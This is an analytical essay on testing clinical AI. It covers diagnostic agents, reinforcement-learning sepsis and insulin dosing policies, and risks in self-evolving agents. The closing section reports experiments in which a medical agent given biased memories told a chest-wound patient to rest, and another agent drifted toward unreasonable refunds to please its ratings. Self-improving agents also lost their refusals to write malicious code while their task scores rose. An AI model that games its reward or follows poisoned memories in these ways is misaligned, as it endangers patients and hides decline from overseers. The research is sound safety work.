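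The doctors had to work through text chat and checkboxes, which was unfamiliar to them. The referees' reports, in *Nature*'s *Peer Review File* (2026), show that such a set-up can easily mislead. In the first version of the study, MIRA scored 94.6% for listing patients' usual medicines and the doctors scored 5.1%, largely because they got no credit for writing "continue home meds". One referee also objected that the only human group was mostly residents. The published study adds the four board-certified physicians.

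MIRA's treatment was good but uneven. It followed medication guidelines more often than the doctors did, by about 35 percentage points on average. However, pneumonia was the only condition for which its antibiotic choices met the guidelines for every patient. A physician checked 468 prescriptions that MIRA wrote for 56 patients and found that 11 had the wrong numerical dose and 15 had the wrong route, such as a tablet instead of an injection.

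### What zero errors can prove

The same physician screened MIRA's treatment of the 56 patients for serious dangers, including severe drug interactions, allergies and doses unsuitable for failing kidneys, and found none. The physician considered the three duplicated treatments reasonable but unclearly written.

Finding no dangerous errors doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each prescription has a chance $p$ of being dangerous, independently of the others, the chance of finding no dangerous ones among $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

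$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If a reviewer checked 500 prescriptions and found no dangerous error, the true rate could still be about $3/500$, or 0.6%. At that rate, a hospital that wrote 5,000 prescriptions a day would issue about 30 dangerous ones.

For MIRA, $n$ should be the 56 patients, because the physician judged safety patient by patient. Although the physician found no dangers, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about $3/56$, or roughly one patient in twenty. Using the 468 prescriptions instead would lower that figure to 0.6%, but drugs for the same patient aren't independent, because one misread kidney test can make several doses wrong. The calculation also assumes that the physician notices every danger and that the agent stays the same, whereas each new lesson could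 change a self-evolving agent's rate.

### What old records leave out

DxEvolve's lessons, MIRA's cases and AgentClinic's hospital cases all come from the same Boston hospital. This large academic centre performs more rare surgery than most hospitals and has its own practices for ordering tests. DxEvolve's Beijing patients are a welcome exception. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, a 2026 study that adapts MIRA's design to models running on a hospital's own computers, adds cases from a separate benchmark, VivaBench.

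The way the team selected cases also made MIRA's test easier than real emergency medicine. The team included only patients whose emergency diagnosis matched the final one, which excluded those who were misdiagnosed at first and whom a second opinion could help most. Everyone in the main test had also been admitted to hospital, so the team wrote 80 extra cases, based on real ones, to test whether MIRA would send the right people home. MIRA admitted every patient who needed admission, but it also admitted six of the 20 patients with a blood clot in the lung who could safely have gone home.

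A deeper problem is that the record has no results for tests the original doctors never ordered. An agent that suspects a rare disease and orders the one test that would reveal it may be right but look wasteful. A missing result can also be a clue, so the Gatekeeper in Microsoft's benchmark makes up a result instead. An agent that learns can take a lasting wrong lesson from such cases, as EvoClinician did when it learned to avoid neurological examinations. DxEvolve's closer match to the hospital's test orders is also weak evidence of good judgement, because the LLM saw those orders when it wrote the lessons.

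The recorded diagnosis can also be wrong, or rest on information that arrived days after the emergency visit. This probably matters more for pneumonia, which doctors often diagnose on uncertain evidence, than for appendicitis, which a surgeon can see. A physician who reviewed 90 of MIRA's cases agreed with every recorded diagnosis, but could see the diagnosis beforehand.

Finally, the LLMs may have seen the cases during training. Ferber and colleagues think this is unlikely for MIMIC-IV, because researchers must register to use it, but they can't rule it out and say MIRA's accuracy may be an upper bound. EvoClinician's journal cases are more likely to have been in the training data. Familiar cases would inflate an agent's score both with and without memory, so they would distort the scores more than the gain from learning.

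### Which gains come from learning?

The most important control is the same agent without its memory, tested on the same patients. Ren and colleagues ran this comparison, and their 9.1-point gain in Boston amounts to a net increase of about 36 correct diagnoses among 400 patients. Memory might have corrected 40 diagnoses and introduced four errors, or corrected 100 and introduced 64, and a hospital would judge these results very differently. The team analyses only the patients whom memory helped.

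Removing the memory also removes the hint that only four diseases are possible. A fairer comparison would give the agent without memory a fixed page naming the four diseases and the usual tests for each. Researchers could also replace the lessons with ones from unrelated patients, such as people with chest pain. If accuracy still rose, the gain would come from the extra text or the extra step rather than from experience.

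Researchers should shuffle the order of the cases as well. DxEvolve and EvoClinician each learned from a single fixed sequence. An agent that sees three odd cases of pancreatitis first may write rules that affect how it handles the next hundred patients. Repeating the whole process with, say, 20 random orders would show how much of the gain depends on case order.

The agent must also be tested on different patients than the ones it learned from. Pancreatitis often recurs, so the same patient can appear in a database several times, and an agent might do well on the second visit because it had stored a lesson from the first. Ren and colleagues kept the learning and test visits separate, but one patient's visits could still fall into both sets. Their Beijing test largely avoids this problem, so its five-point gain is better evidence of learning than the nine-point gain in Boston.

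## Can reinforcement learning be trusted to advise on treatment?

When an agent diagnoses appendicitis from an old record, researchers can compare its answer with the recorded diagnosis. A recommended dose is harder to check, because the record shows only how the patient fared on the dose the doctors chose. Reinforcement learning can produce a dosing policy from such records, but it is hard to tell whether that policy is better than the doctors'.

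Much of the work on this problem concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages the body's own organs. Blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids, which fill the blood vessels, and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten them. Too much of either can do harm, and doctors disagree widely about how to balance the two. They have to decide again every few hours as the patient's condition changes.

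The systems in this section learn a policy from old records, and developers then test that fixed policy. None of them is an LLM agent. If an LLM agent learned to prescribe from its patients' outcomes, the same problem of judging the policy would arise every time the agent changed.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known example dates from 2018. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used 17,083 intensive-care stays from an earlier release of the Boston database that later supplied cases for MIRA and DxEvolve. They turned each stay into a sequence of decisions:

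- **States.** The software cut up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and summarised each step with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. It then sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar patients. Each group is a state.
- **Actions.** Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, each including none, make 25 combinations.
- **Rewards.** A patient who was alive after 90 days earned +100, and one who died earned −100. Nothing in between counted.

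The team then counted what followed each choice. If 200 patients in state 300 received a certain combination and 50 of them were in state 412 four hours later, the model puts the probability of that move at 25%. With these probabilities, written $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the software can calculate how good each action is in each state:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

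$Q(s,a)$ is the total reward expected after giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best treatment at every later step. $R(s')$ is the reward for reaching state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less, so survival 18 steps away is worth about 83 points instead of 100. The software started with a random policy, calculated the value of every treatment in each state under that policy, switched to the best treatment for each state, and repeated this until the policy stopped changing. The final policy is a table that gives one of the 25 combinations for each of the 750 states.

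Komorowski and colleagues built 500 such tables from different groupings of the patients and kept the one with the highest value by a cautious estimate. They then tested it on 79,073 stays in 128 other American intensive-care units. On the scale from −100 to +100, they estimated the value of the doctors' treatment at 56.9 and the AI Clinician's at 84.5. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Patients whose actual doses were close to its recommendations had the lowest death rate. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the value of its treatments was "on average reliably higher" than the doctors'.

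### Scoring a policy nobody has followed

No patient had ever been treated by the AI Clinician, so those values came from off-policy evaluation. The usual method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to patients whom doctors happened to treat as the new policy would have. For patient $i$, the weight is

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T_i} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_e$ is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received at step $t$, and $\pi_b$ is the probability that the doctors would. *Weighted* importance sampling, which the team used, then takes an average of the patients' total rewards $R_i$:

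$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The *effective sample size* $n_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of patients who determine the average. Suppose three patients have weights of 8, 1 and 1. The first survived and the others died, so the estimate is $(800 - 100 - 100)/10 = 60$, which looks good. If the first patient had died too, it would be −100. The effective sample size is $100/66$, or about 1.5.

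This number falls quickly as treatment gets longer. If a policy matches the doctors' decisions at 60% of steps, independently each time, the chance that it matches all 18 steps in 72 hours is $0.6^{18}$, or about one in 10,000. A database of 17,000 stays would contain about two in which the doctors did exactly what the policy recommends.

Komorowski and colleagues relaxed the requirement by evaluating a version of the policy that follows its own recommendation 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% over the other 24 treatments. Every patient then gets some weight, but if doctors were equally likely to choose any treatment, one departure from the policy's recommendation would cut a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400. In the invented database, about 21 patients would have treatment that departed from the policy exactly once, and together they would carry about a hundredth of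 the weight of one patient whose treatment matched it throughout.

In practice, agreement between a policy and doctors isn't independent from one step to the next, so the patients who count in an evaluation may also be unlike the rest. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including three of the AI Clinician's developers, learned a similar sepsis policy and tried to evaluate it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 patients had any weight in the evaluation. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for patients in general, so they weren't typical. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

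How the learned policy compared with the doctors also depended on which estimator the team used. One estimator rated the policy above the doctors. Another showed no clear lead and ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others. The only patients whose treatment matches that policy are those who needed no fluids or vasopressors, and most of them survive.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed the same oddity in the original AI Clinician results, where giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' care. They argued that the method doesn't grade the AI Clinician on hard cases. A patient who dies despite good care counts fully against the doctors but hardly against a policy that would have done something else.

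The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the no-drug score comes from the healthiest patients, but pointed out that their policy gives more vasopressor than doctors do, so it can't be benefiting in the same way. They are right that the AI Clinician isn't a disguised policy of doing nothing. However, they accept that the method can score a policy on an unrepresentative group, and they don't report how many patients effectively supported the score of 84.5.

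That figure is doubtful because it implies a larger drop in deaths than adjusting fluids and vasopressors is likely to achieve. Gottesman and colleagues convert values into death rates with $V \approx \gamma^{T}(100 - 200m)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $T$ the average number of steps and $m$ the share of patients who die. With about 14 steps, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in hospital. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to less than 2%, or about 8% without discounting.

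The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations is even weaker evidence. Gottesman and colleagues plotted death rates against the gap between actual and recommended doses for three policies: one learned from data, one that picked doses at random, and one that never treated anybody. All three produced a U-shape, with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. Most recommended doses are tiny compared with the largest that doctors give, so a big gap usually means that the patient received a lot of the drug, and patients who receive a lot are usually very ill.

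### Why a useful drug can look deadly

Statisticians call this *confounding*: something that influences the treatment also influences the outcome. Suppose a vasopressor saves lives among both moderately and severely ill patients, but doctors give it mainly to the severely ill. These numbers are invented:

| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 4 of 50 (8%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |
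| Severely ill | 180 of 450 (40%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Everyone | 184 of 500 (37%) | 70 of 500 (14%) |

A program given only the bottom row would learn to withhold a drug that works. One also given data on how ill each patient was could compare within the upper rows and get the right answer. However, no statistical test can prove that the records contain everything that mattered. The AI Clinician's data included many measures of illness, but doctors also act on things a database may lack, such as mottled skin, a nurse's worry or a CT scan described over the phone.

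When doctors judge that treatment has become futile, they may stop vasopressors and let the patient die comfortably. Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose records fitted this pattern, because a program can't learn to keep people alive from decisions that had a different aim.

Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Withholding treatment looked promising because the data included almost no examples of its outcome in these patients. An experienced doctor would spot this mistake at once, but a good average score could hide it.

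### What 750 states leave out

The AI Clinician uses only the patient's current state, so it can't distinguish a blood pressure of 68 that is rising from one that is falling. It also averages data over four-hour steps, which can hide changes that happen within minutes. If a patient's pressure collapses at one o'clock and recovers at two because a doctor started a vasopressor, the average for the step may look normal. Jeter and colleagues point out that the program could then learn that people with normal blood pressure need vasopressors.

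The grouping into states is also partly arbitrary. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 groups five times, changing only the random starting point. The treatments recommended by the later runs matched those of the first only 26% of the time. With 200 groups, agreement with the first run fell to 14%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* found similar instability in sepsis policies that use neural networks instead of fixed groups. Changing the input variables, the length of each time step, the reward or the random seed could significantly alter the policy's recommendations.

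In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is coarse and describe it as a compromise with the available data. To show that their model can generate realistic patients, they simulated 2.5 million stays under the doctors' policy, and 22.47% of the patients died, compared with 22.5% in the real data. This is a useful check on the averages, but it provides little evidence of what would happen if patients received different doses, because the model had the most data about the doctors' policy.

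The argument about rewards is more evenly balanced. Jeter and colleagues objected that a program rewarded only for survival never learns that vasopressors raise blood pressure. They built their own version using 5,366 patients and one-hour steps, and published a case in which it recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's pressure was below the usual target of 65. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a different model and a hand-picked patient, and that the patient's doctors had also tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours. They argued that survival is what matters to patients, and cited trials in which treatments improved the numbers on the monitor but didn't help people live longer, or even left them worse off.

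A single case can't show how often a policy fails, but it does show that a policy can score well overall and still neglect a patient in obvious danger. Rewarding a program for blood pressure alone would be worse. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) warns that such a reward could teach the program to push vasopressor doses high enough to cause lasting harm.

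The actions available to a program can also distort its policy. In one of the 2018 experiments, a program whose only treatment option was a ventilator used it noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed help, but ventilation was the only help it could give. Once it could also give fluids and vasopressors, the excess ventilation disappeared.

### Keeping the policy close to the doctors

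The most practical response to these objections is to keep the policy close to doctors' usual practice. Komorowski and colleagues excluded transitions that appeared fewer than five times in the training data, and they describe the AI Clinician as choosing the best among treatments that doctors already use fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the patients had received the treatment it recommended. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, 5% or fewer had received it.

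Gottesman and colleagues advise keeping a policy closer to current practice than that. A policy that resembles current practice matches the treatment more patients received, so researchers have more data to evaluate it. It also has less room to improve on what doctors do. On this view, reinforcement learning should refine existing care, for instance by finding which of two common doses works better in a certain kind of patient, and shouldn't be expected to discover a treatment nobody has tried. Offering several acceptable doses instead of one would also raise the effective sample size and leave the choice to the doctor.

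Developers could also add hard safety rules, such as an alarm whenever the policy recommends no treatment for a patient whose blood pressure keeps falling. These rules would catch the crudest errors, but they are hard to write for sepsis because doctors disagree on the right blood pressure target, and randomised trials found no difference in mortality between the targets they compared.

In 2019, the AI Clinician's developers wrote that it was "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device that recommends drug doses directly to patients, and they called for prospective tests.

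### When to start vasopressin

A newer study addresses a narrower question and tests the answer on far more hospitals. Doctors usually treat septic shock with norepinephrine, a vasopressor, and sometimes add a second, vasopressin, but nobody knows exactly when to add it. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. Every hour, the policy chooses whether to start vasopressin or wait. Its reward combines survival with blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, organ function and lactate, a chemical that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.

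The team then tested the fixed policy on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

| | What doctors did | What the policy recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

When doctors' decisions matched the policy's, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower, after the team adjusted for recorded differences between patients (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds a certain level, did worse than the doctors. The team also ran two checks where they expected no link, one of which tested whether matching the policy predicted dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. Neither found a significant link.

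This is much better evidence than there was for the AI Clinician. One-hour steps follow the patient more closely, a yes-or-no decision leaves fewer ways for the policy to differ from doctors, and the reward includes short-term signs as well as survival. Yet the policy would nearly triple the use of vasopressin, which is a large change from current practice. Among the 2,362 patients for whom the policy recommended vasopressin and doctors started it, only 14% received it in the recommended hour.

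Kalimouttou and colleagues also calculated how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result away. Because death was common, the standard method takes the square root of the odds ratio, $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$, as an approximate ratio of risks. The *E-value* is then

$$E = \tfrac{1}{0.9} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{0.9}\left(\tfrac{1}{0.9} - 1\right)} \approx 1.46$$

A hidden factor could explain the whole association if it made patients about 1.46 times as likely to receive matching treatment and lowered their risk of death by the same factor. A factor that strong would not be unusual in intensive care. The records didn't include where the infection was or how soon surgeons dealt with its source, and a team that drains an abscess quickly may well also start vasopressin early.

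The result also depended on the team's settings. It was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps, gave every part of the reward equal weight, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. In the Pittsburgh hospitals, adding information about the hospital and the intensive-care unit moved the odds ratio to 0.87, with an interval that just included 1, which means no effect.

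Other evidence is inconclusive. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths, but they didn't tailor the starting time to each patient. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, drawing on another 2025 study of old records, suggests that the severity of shock matters more than any cutoff in hours. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, says the OVISS study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

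A randomised trial could show whether following the model's advice reduces deaths. If 40% of patients would otherwise die and the odds ratio of 0.81 were real, a trial with about 3,000 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to bring the model into clinical use.

### What doctors do with imperfect advice

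A policy that performs well on average can still perform poorly in the cases where doctors most want help. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a sepsis model that compares each patient with similar past patients and recommends the fluid and vasopressor doses with the lowest predicted risk of death. The model is simpler than the AI Clinician because it looks only one step ahead, but the team evaluated it with the same method, weighted importance sampling.

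Across 6,928 patients, the model's recommendations scored about three points higher than the doctors' treatment. A hospital that looked only at this overall score would have missed that they scored about three points lower than the doctors' treatment among patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems. That deficit could be due to chance, but the model's performance relative to the doctors was significantly worse for these patients than for others. Severity alone didn't explain the difference, because the model did about as well on very ill patients as on the rest.

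The team then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult written cases each. For all but one case, a physician saw one of three kinds of advice. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

| Advice shown | Best treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
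| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | n/a |

Physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid did significantly worse than those who saw a single recommendation, although such a list seems a sensible use of old records because it leaves doctors free to choose among everything else. When the list wrongly included a good treatment, the share of physicians choosing that treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Many physicians also said they would rather know what to do.

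Physicians did best with a single recommendation, even though it was usually wrong, but none of the three groups given advice did significantly better than physicians without it. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a neighbouring dose, and these choices were much better than those further away. Sivaraman and colleagues think the recommendation prompted physicians to look at the case again. The study used written cases rather than real patients, but it is a good reason to test a policy together with the doctors who will use it. It does not show that bad advice is harmless, because physicians who saw a recommendation chose that treatment more often than unaided physicians did, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations.

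### Trials of learned insulin doses

Insulin dosing is easier for reinforcement learning than sepsis treatment. The effect of a dose shows up in the patient's blood sugar within hours, so a program can receive a reward at every step rather than only once the patient has survived or died. Doctors can also correct a slightly wrong dose the next day.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used the records of 12,981 hospital patients to train a *patient model*, which predicts how blood sugar will respond to insulin. A second program then learned to choose doses by testing them on this model, much as doctor agents learn from simulated patients. To keep the doses reasonable, the team trained the second program at the same time to imitate doctors' prescriptions.

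The patient model's predictions were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L on held-out patients. The target range is 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L, so if the model predicts 5.5, the real figure could be a dangerously low 3.4. Imitating doctors' doses presumably protects against some of these errors.

The team compared the finished system with 15 doctors on 40 patients, using doses chosen by an expert panel as the standard. The system's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. The team then tested the system in a trial with 16 people in hospital. Their average daily blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

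The trial had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the fall in blood sugar came from the system. Blood sugar often improves when people go into hospital, eat regular meals and have staff check their insulin several times a day. With only 16 patients, the true rate of severe episodes could also be as high as almost one patient in five, by the rule of three. Wang and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and ask for larger ones.

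*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a related randomised trial, which compared an AI dosing system with senior endocrinologists treating hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Over five days, patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range in the AI group and 73.6% in the doctors' group, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review. The confidence interval for the 2.7-point difference, −2.7 to 8.0, was enough to show that the system was not meaningfully worse than the specialists. The system caused no severe episodes. The review describes it as driven by machine learning, which covers many methods besides reinforcement learning. AJMC (2025) notes that all the hospitals were in China and that the patients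 were on specialist diabetes wards, where staff are unusually well placed to catch a bad dose.

Some algorithms that aren't described as using reinforcement learning have also done well outside hospital. One from the University of Virginia recommends a new insulin dose every week. In a 16-week trial with 30 people, the time its users' blood sugar spent in a safe range rose from 54.1% to 75.3%, while for people who monitored themselves it rose from 50.2% to 55.3%, as Healthcare Purchasing News reports in *New Algorithm That Recommends Insulin Dose Adjustments Shows Promise* (2026). *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* describes a 12-week trial with 84 people who have type 1 diabetes. The system lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months, by 0.40 percentage points more than a standard dose calculator. A hospital considering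 a reinforcement-learned policy should ask whether it beats these simpler methods, which a comparison with self-monitoring can't show.

The weekly systems adjust the dose as an individual's readings come in, but this is not self-evolution, just as a doctor agent does not evolve by revising its view of one patient. Wang and colleagues' system also learned its policy from records before the trial. None of these trials reports a policy that used one patient's results to change how it treated the next, so their good safety records apply to policies that, as far as the reports show, had finished learning.

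A policy that did keep learning would gradually make its own data less useful. If it recommended early vasopressin and doctors complied, new records would contain fewer patients who started late, and the next version would have little to compare early treatment with. A hospital could prevent this by choosing at random between two doses whenever the doctor considers both reasonable and the patient has agreed. That would also remove the confounding, because a random choice doesn't depend on how ill the patient looks.

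## What can go wrong when a clinical agent keeps changing itself?

A dosing policy that keeps learning can spoil its own data, and an agent that rewrites its memory, tools or weights can get worse in several other ways. Most of these require neither an attacker nor a software bug, because the agent's advice can deteriorate even when it works as its developers designed it. Almost all the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, many on agents that write code or browse websites.

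### A bad lesson enters the memory

Suppose the rule about blisters leads the agent to diagnose shingles in the woman with pemphigoid. If nobody corrects the diagnosis, the agent stores the consultation as a success, and the case then looks like a second piece of evidence for the rule.

*Hippo* (2026) describes this happening to an agent that worked on GitLab, a website where programmers share code. One task asked which of a user's projects had more than 100 stars, and the correct answer was "N/A". The program that wrote the lessons had access to that answer, and it wrote one that said to answer "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. The agent retrieved this lesson for three related tasks, answered "N/A" each time, and failed all eight attempts at each, because those tasks had projects to name.

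A later version hid the answer from the lesson writer and stopped learning from lucky successes. Its new lesson explained how to sort the projects by stars and check the numbers, and the agent succeeded in all 24 attempts. Both changes were made at once, so we can't tell which one helped. The experiment wasn't medical, but Agent Hospital and DxEvolve also let the LLM see the correct diagnosis when it writes a lesson. The bad GitLab lesson was true but incomplete, so a human reviewer might well have approved it.

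An agent may relearn a bad rule that has been deleted. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes this loop as *error reproduction*. Suppose a dermatologist deletes the blister rule, but the memory still holds 30 consultations in which the agent followed it and diagnosed shingles. The next time the agent looks for patterns in its past cases, it can infer the same rule again. The only direct evidence for this loop is that later rules were associated with earlier ones.

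The team's performance tests are more informative. They covered simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments, each with three LLMs. In seven of the nine comparisons, agents given both their stored rules and their stored records were less successful than agents given only the records. The team's remedy is to keep only the records and their outcomes, write new guidance for each task when it seems useful, and then discard it. This method scored highest in seven of the nine comparisons. A serious drawback in a hospital would be that a dermatologist can't review a rule that exists only during the consultation.

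An agent's records can also carry errors. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) tested an agent that plans a car's path and learns from its own earlier plans, which are never quite perfect. Whichever method it used to choose what to store, the agent did worse than a version that stored the correct path each time. A clinical agent often can't store the correct answer because it doesn't have one.

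### The agent learns to please its judge

Developers usually reward the agent for something quicker to measure than the patient's long-term health, such as a satisfaction score or an LLM judge's opinion. The agent then repeats whatever earned the reward, even when it no longer helps the patient.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested a medical agent whose memory held invented records of past consultations. In these records, reassuring patients earned high satisfaction scores 99% of the time. Sending them to the emergency department did so only 1% of the time, because patients whose chest pain turned out to be panic resented the trip. When a new patient reported being shot in the chest, the agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, recommended rest, water and steady breathing, and cited the scores as its reason.

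The scores reward bad advice even if every badly treated patient complains. Suppose five of 100 people with chest pain are having a heart attack. Using the average scores in the invented records, a false alarm earns 5 out of 100 and reassurance 97. Suppose also that the heart attack patients give 100 if the agent sends them to hospital and 0 if it doesn't. The average scores are then

$$\text{reassure everyone: } 0.95 \times 97 + 0.05 \times 0 \approx 92$$

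$$\text{send everyone: } 0.95 \times 5 + 0.05 \times 100 \approx 10$$

In practice the gap would be wider, because people who die at home don't fill in satisfaction surveys.

Shao and colleagues tested seven LLMs on ten medical cases, with and without memories that the researchers had written to be misleading. In the run that human judges also checked, the automated judge found that the memories had led to inappropriate advice in 50 of the 70 answers. It found no unsafe answers when the models had no memories. The experiment shows that a biased memory can override medical common sense, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would build such a memory by itself.

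One of the team's other agents did build its own memories, while handling simulated customer complaints for 100 rounds. It behaved steadily until about round 60, shortly after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then came to associate refunds with success. A safety check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules lowered the share of unsafe answers across medicine, finance, sales and customer service, but only from 71.8% to 51.4%.

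EvoClinician's rule against neurological examinations is a medical example that nobody planted.

### Rare diseases disappear from the training data

When a model trains on text that an earlier model wrote, rare things can vanish, a process called *model collapse*. Imagine a model that learns the frequency of every disease perfectly and then writes 1,000 new patients. A disease that affects one person in 1,000 will be missing from that set about 37% of the time. A model trained only on the new set then never learns that the disease exists, so it can't come back. If each new model writes another 1,000 patients, the chance $q_k$ that the disease has vanished by round $k$ is approximately

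$$q_{k+1} = e^{\,q_k - 1}, \qquad q_0 = 0$$

which gives 37%, 53%, 63% and 69% over four rounds. Real models can lose rare diseases faster, because they also tend to favour typical outputs.

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested this on real medical documents. They trained a model on human-written records and had it write new ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those, and repeated the process for four generations. Because they started with a fresh copy each time, any decline came from the data, not from accumulated retraining.

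In a test with 216,307 radiology reports, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample the team examined. In a separate test, two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries until they were fit for use, changing about 57% of the first generation's text and about 88% of the text from the last two generations.

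The most worrying result comes from a model that wrote reports on real chest X-rays but learned its wording from the previous generation's reports. The share of reports that gave false reassurance about a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The exact figures may be unreliable because some conflict. The paper reports that detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30%, but also that the model found a collapsed lung in 95% of all images.

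This evidence comes from laboratory experiments on clinical data, under conditions harsher than most developers would choose. Mixing real records into each generation slowed the decline, but generating more artificial records didn't prevent it. AMIE's real transcripts and web passages should offer some similar protection. Agents that change only their memory aren't exposed in the same way, because their LLM retains whatever it learned about rare diseases.

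### New learning damages old skills

A model uses the same weights for many skills, so training that improves one can damage another. Researchers call severe cases *catastrophic forgetting*. A clinical agent that keeps training on coughs might become worse at diagnosing rashes, and its developers wouldn't notice if they tested it only on coughs.

The best evidence again comes from Shao and colleagues, who use the word *misevolution* for harmful changes that an agent's own learning produces. They compared several agents before and after self-improvement. None was medical, and most of the tests measured whether the agent would refuse to write malicious software.

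| What changed | How the agent learned | Safety measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Solved coding problems it had set itself | Refused to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | Practised using a computer | Completed unsafe actions | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | Stored strategies from past coding tasks | Refused to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Control logic | Searched for a better sequence of steps | Refused to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

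The coding problems the agent made for itself contained nothing harmful, but training on them was apparently enough to weaken its earlier safety training. The decline was gradual. For one model, a short course of extra safety training raised its score on a general safety test from 59.5% to 62.75%, recovering most of the drop from the original 64.0%.

The agents also got better at their tasks. The one that stored strategies solved 60% of 50 programming tasks, up from 46%, so developers who tracked only that score would have seen an improvement.

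The agent refused less often even though its weights never changed, so this isn't forgetting in the strict sense. The researchers also added instructions to learn from past successes, which may account for some of the fall. They didn't compare agents before and after changes to their tools, the remaining part that can change. But when eight LLMs made tools and reused them later, an average of 65.5% of the trials were unsafe. In another test, the best of six LLMs refused only 7.3% of outside software projects with hidden malicious code.

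A clinical agent might lose its caution in the same way. This is only an inference, but it's plausible because an agent rewarded for quick diagnoses isn't rewarded for continuing to say that a patient needs to see a doctor in person.

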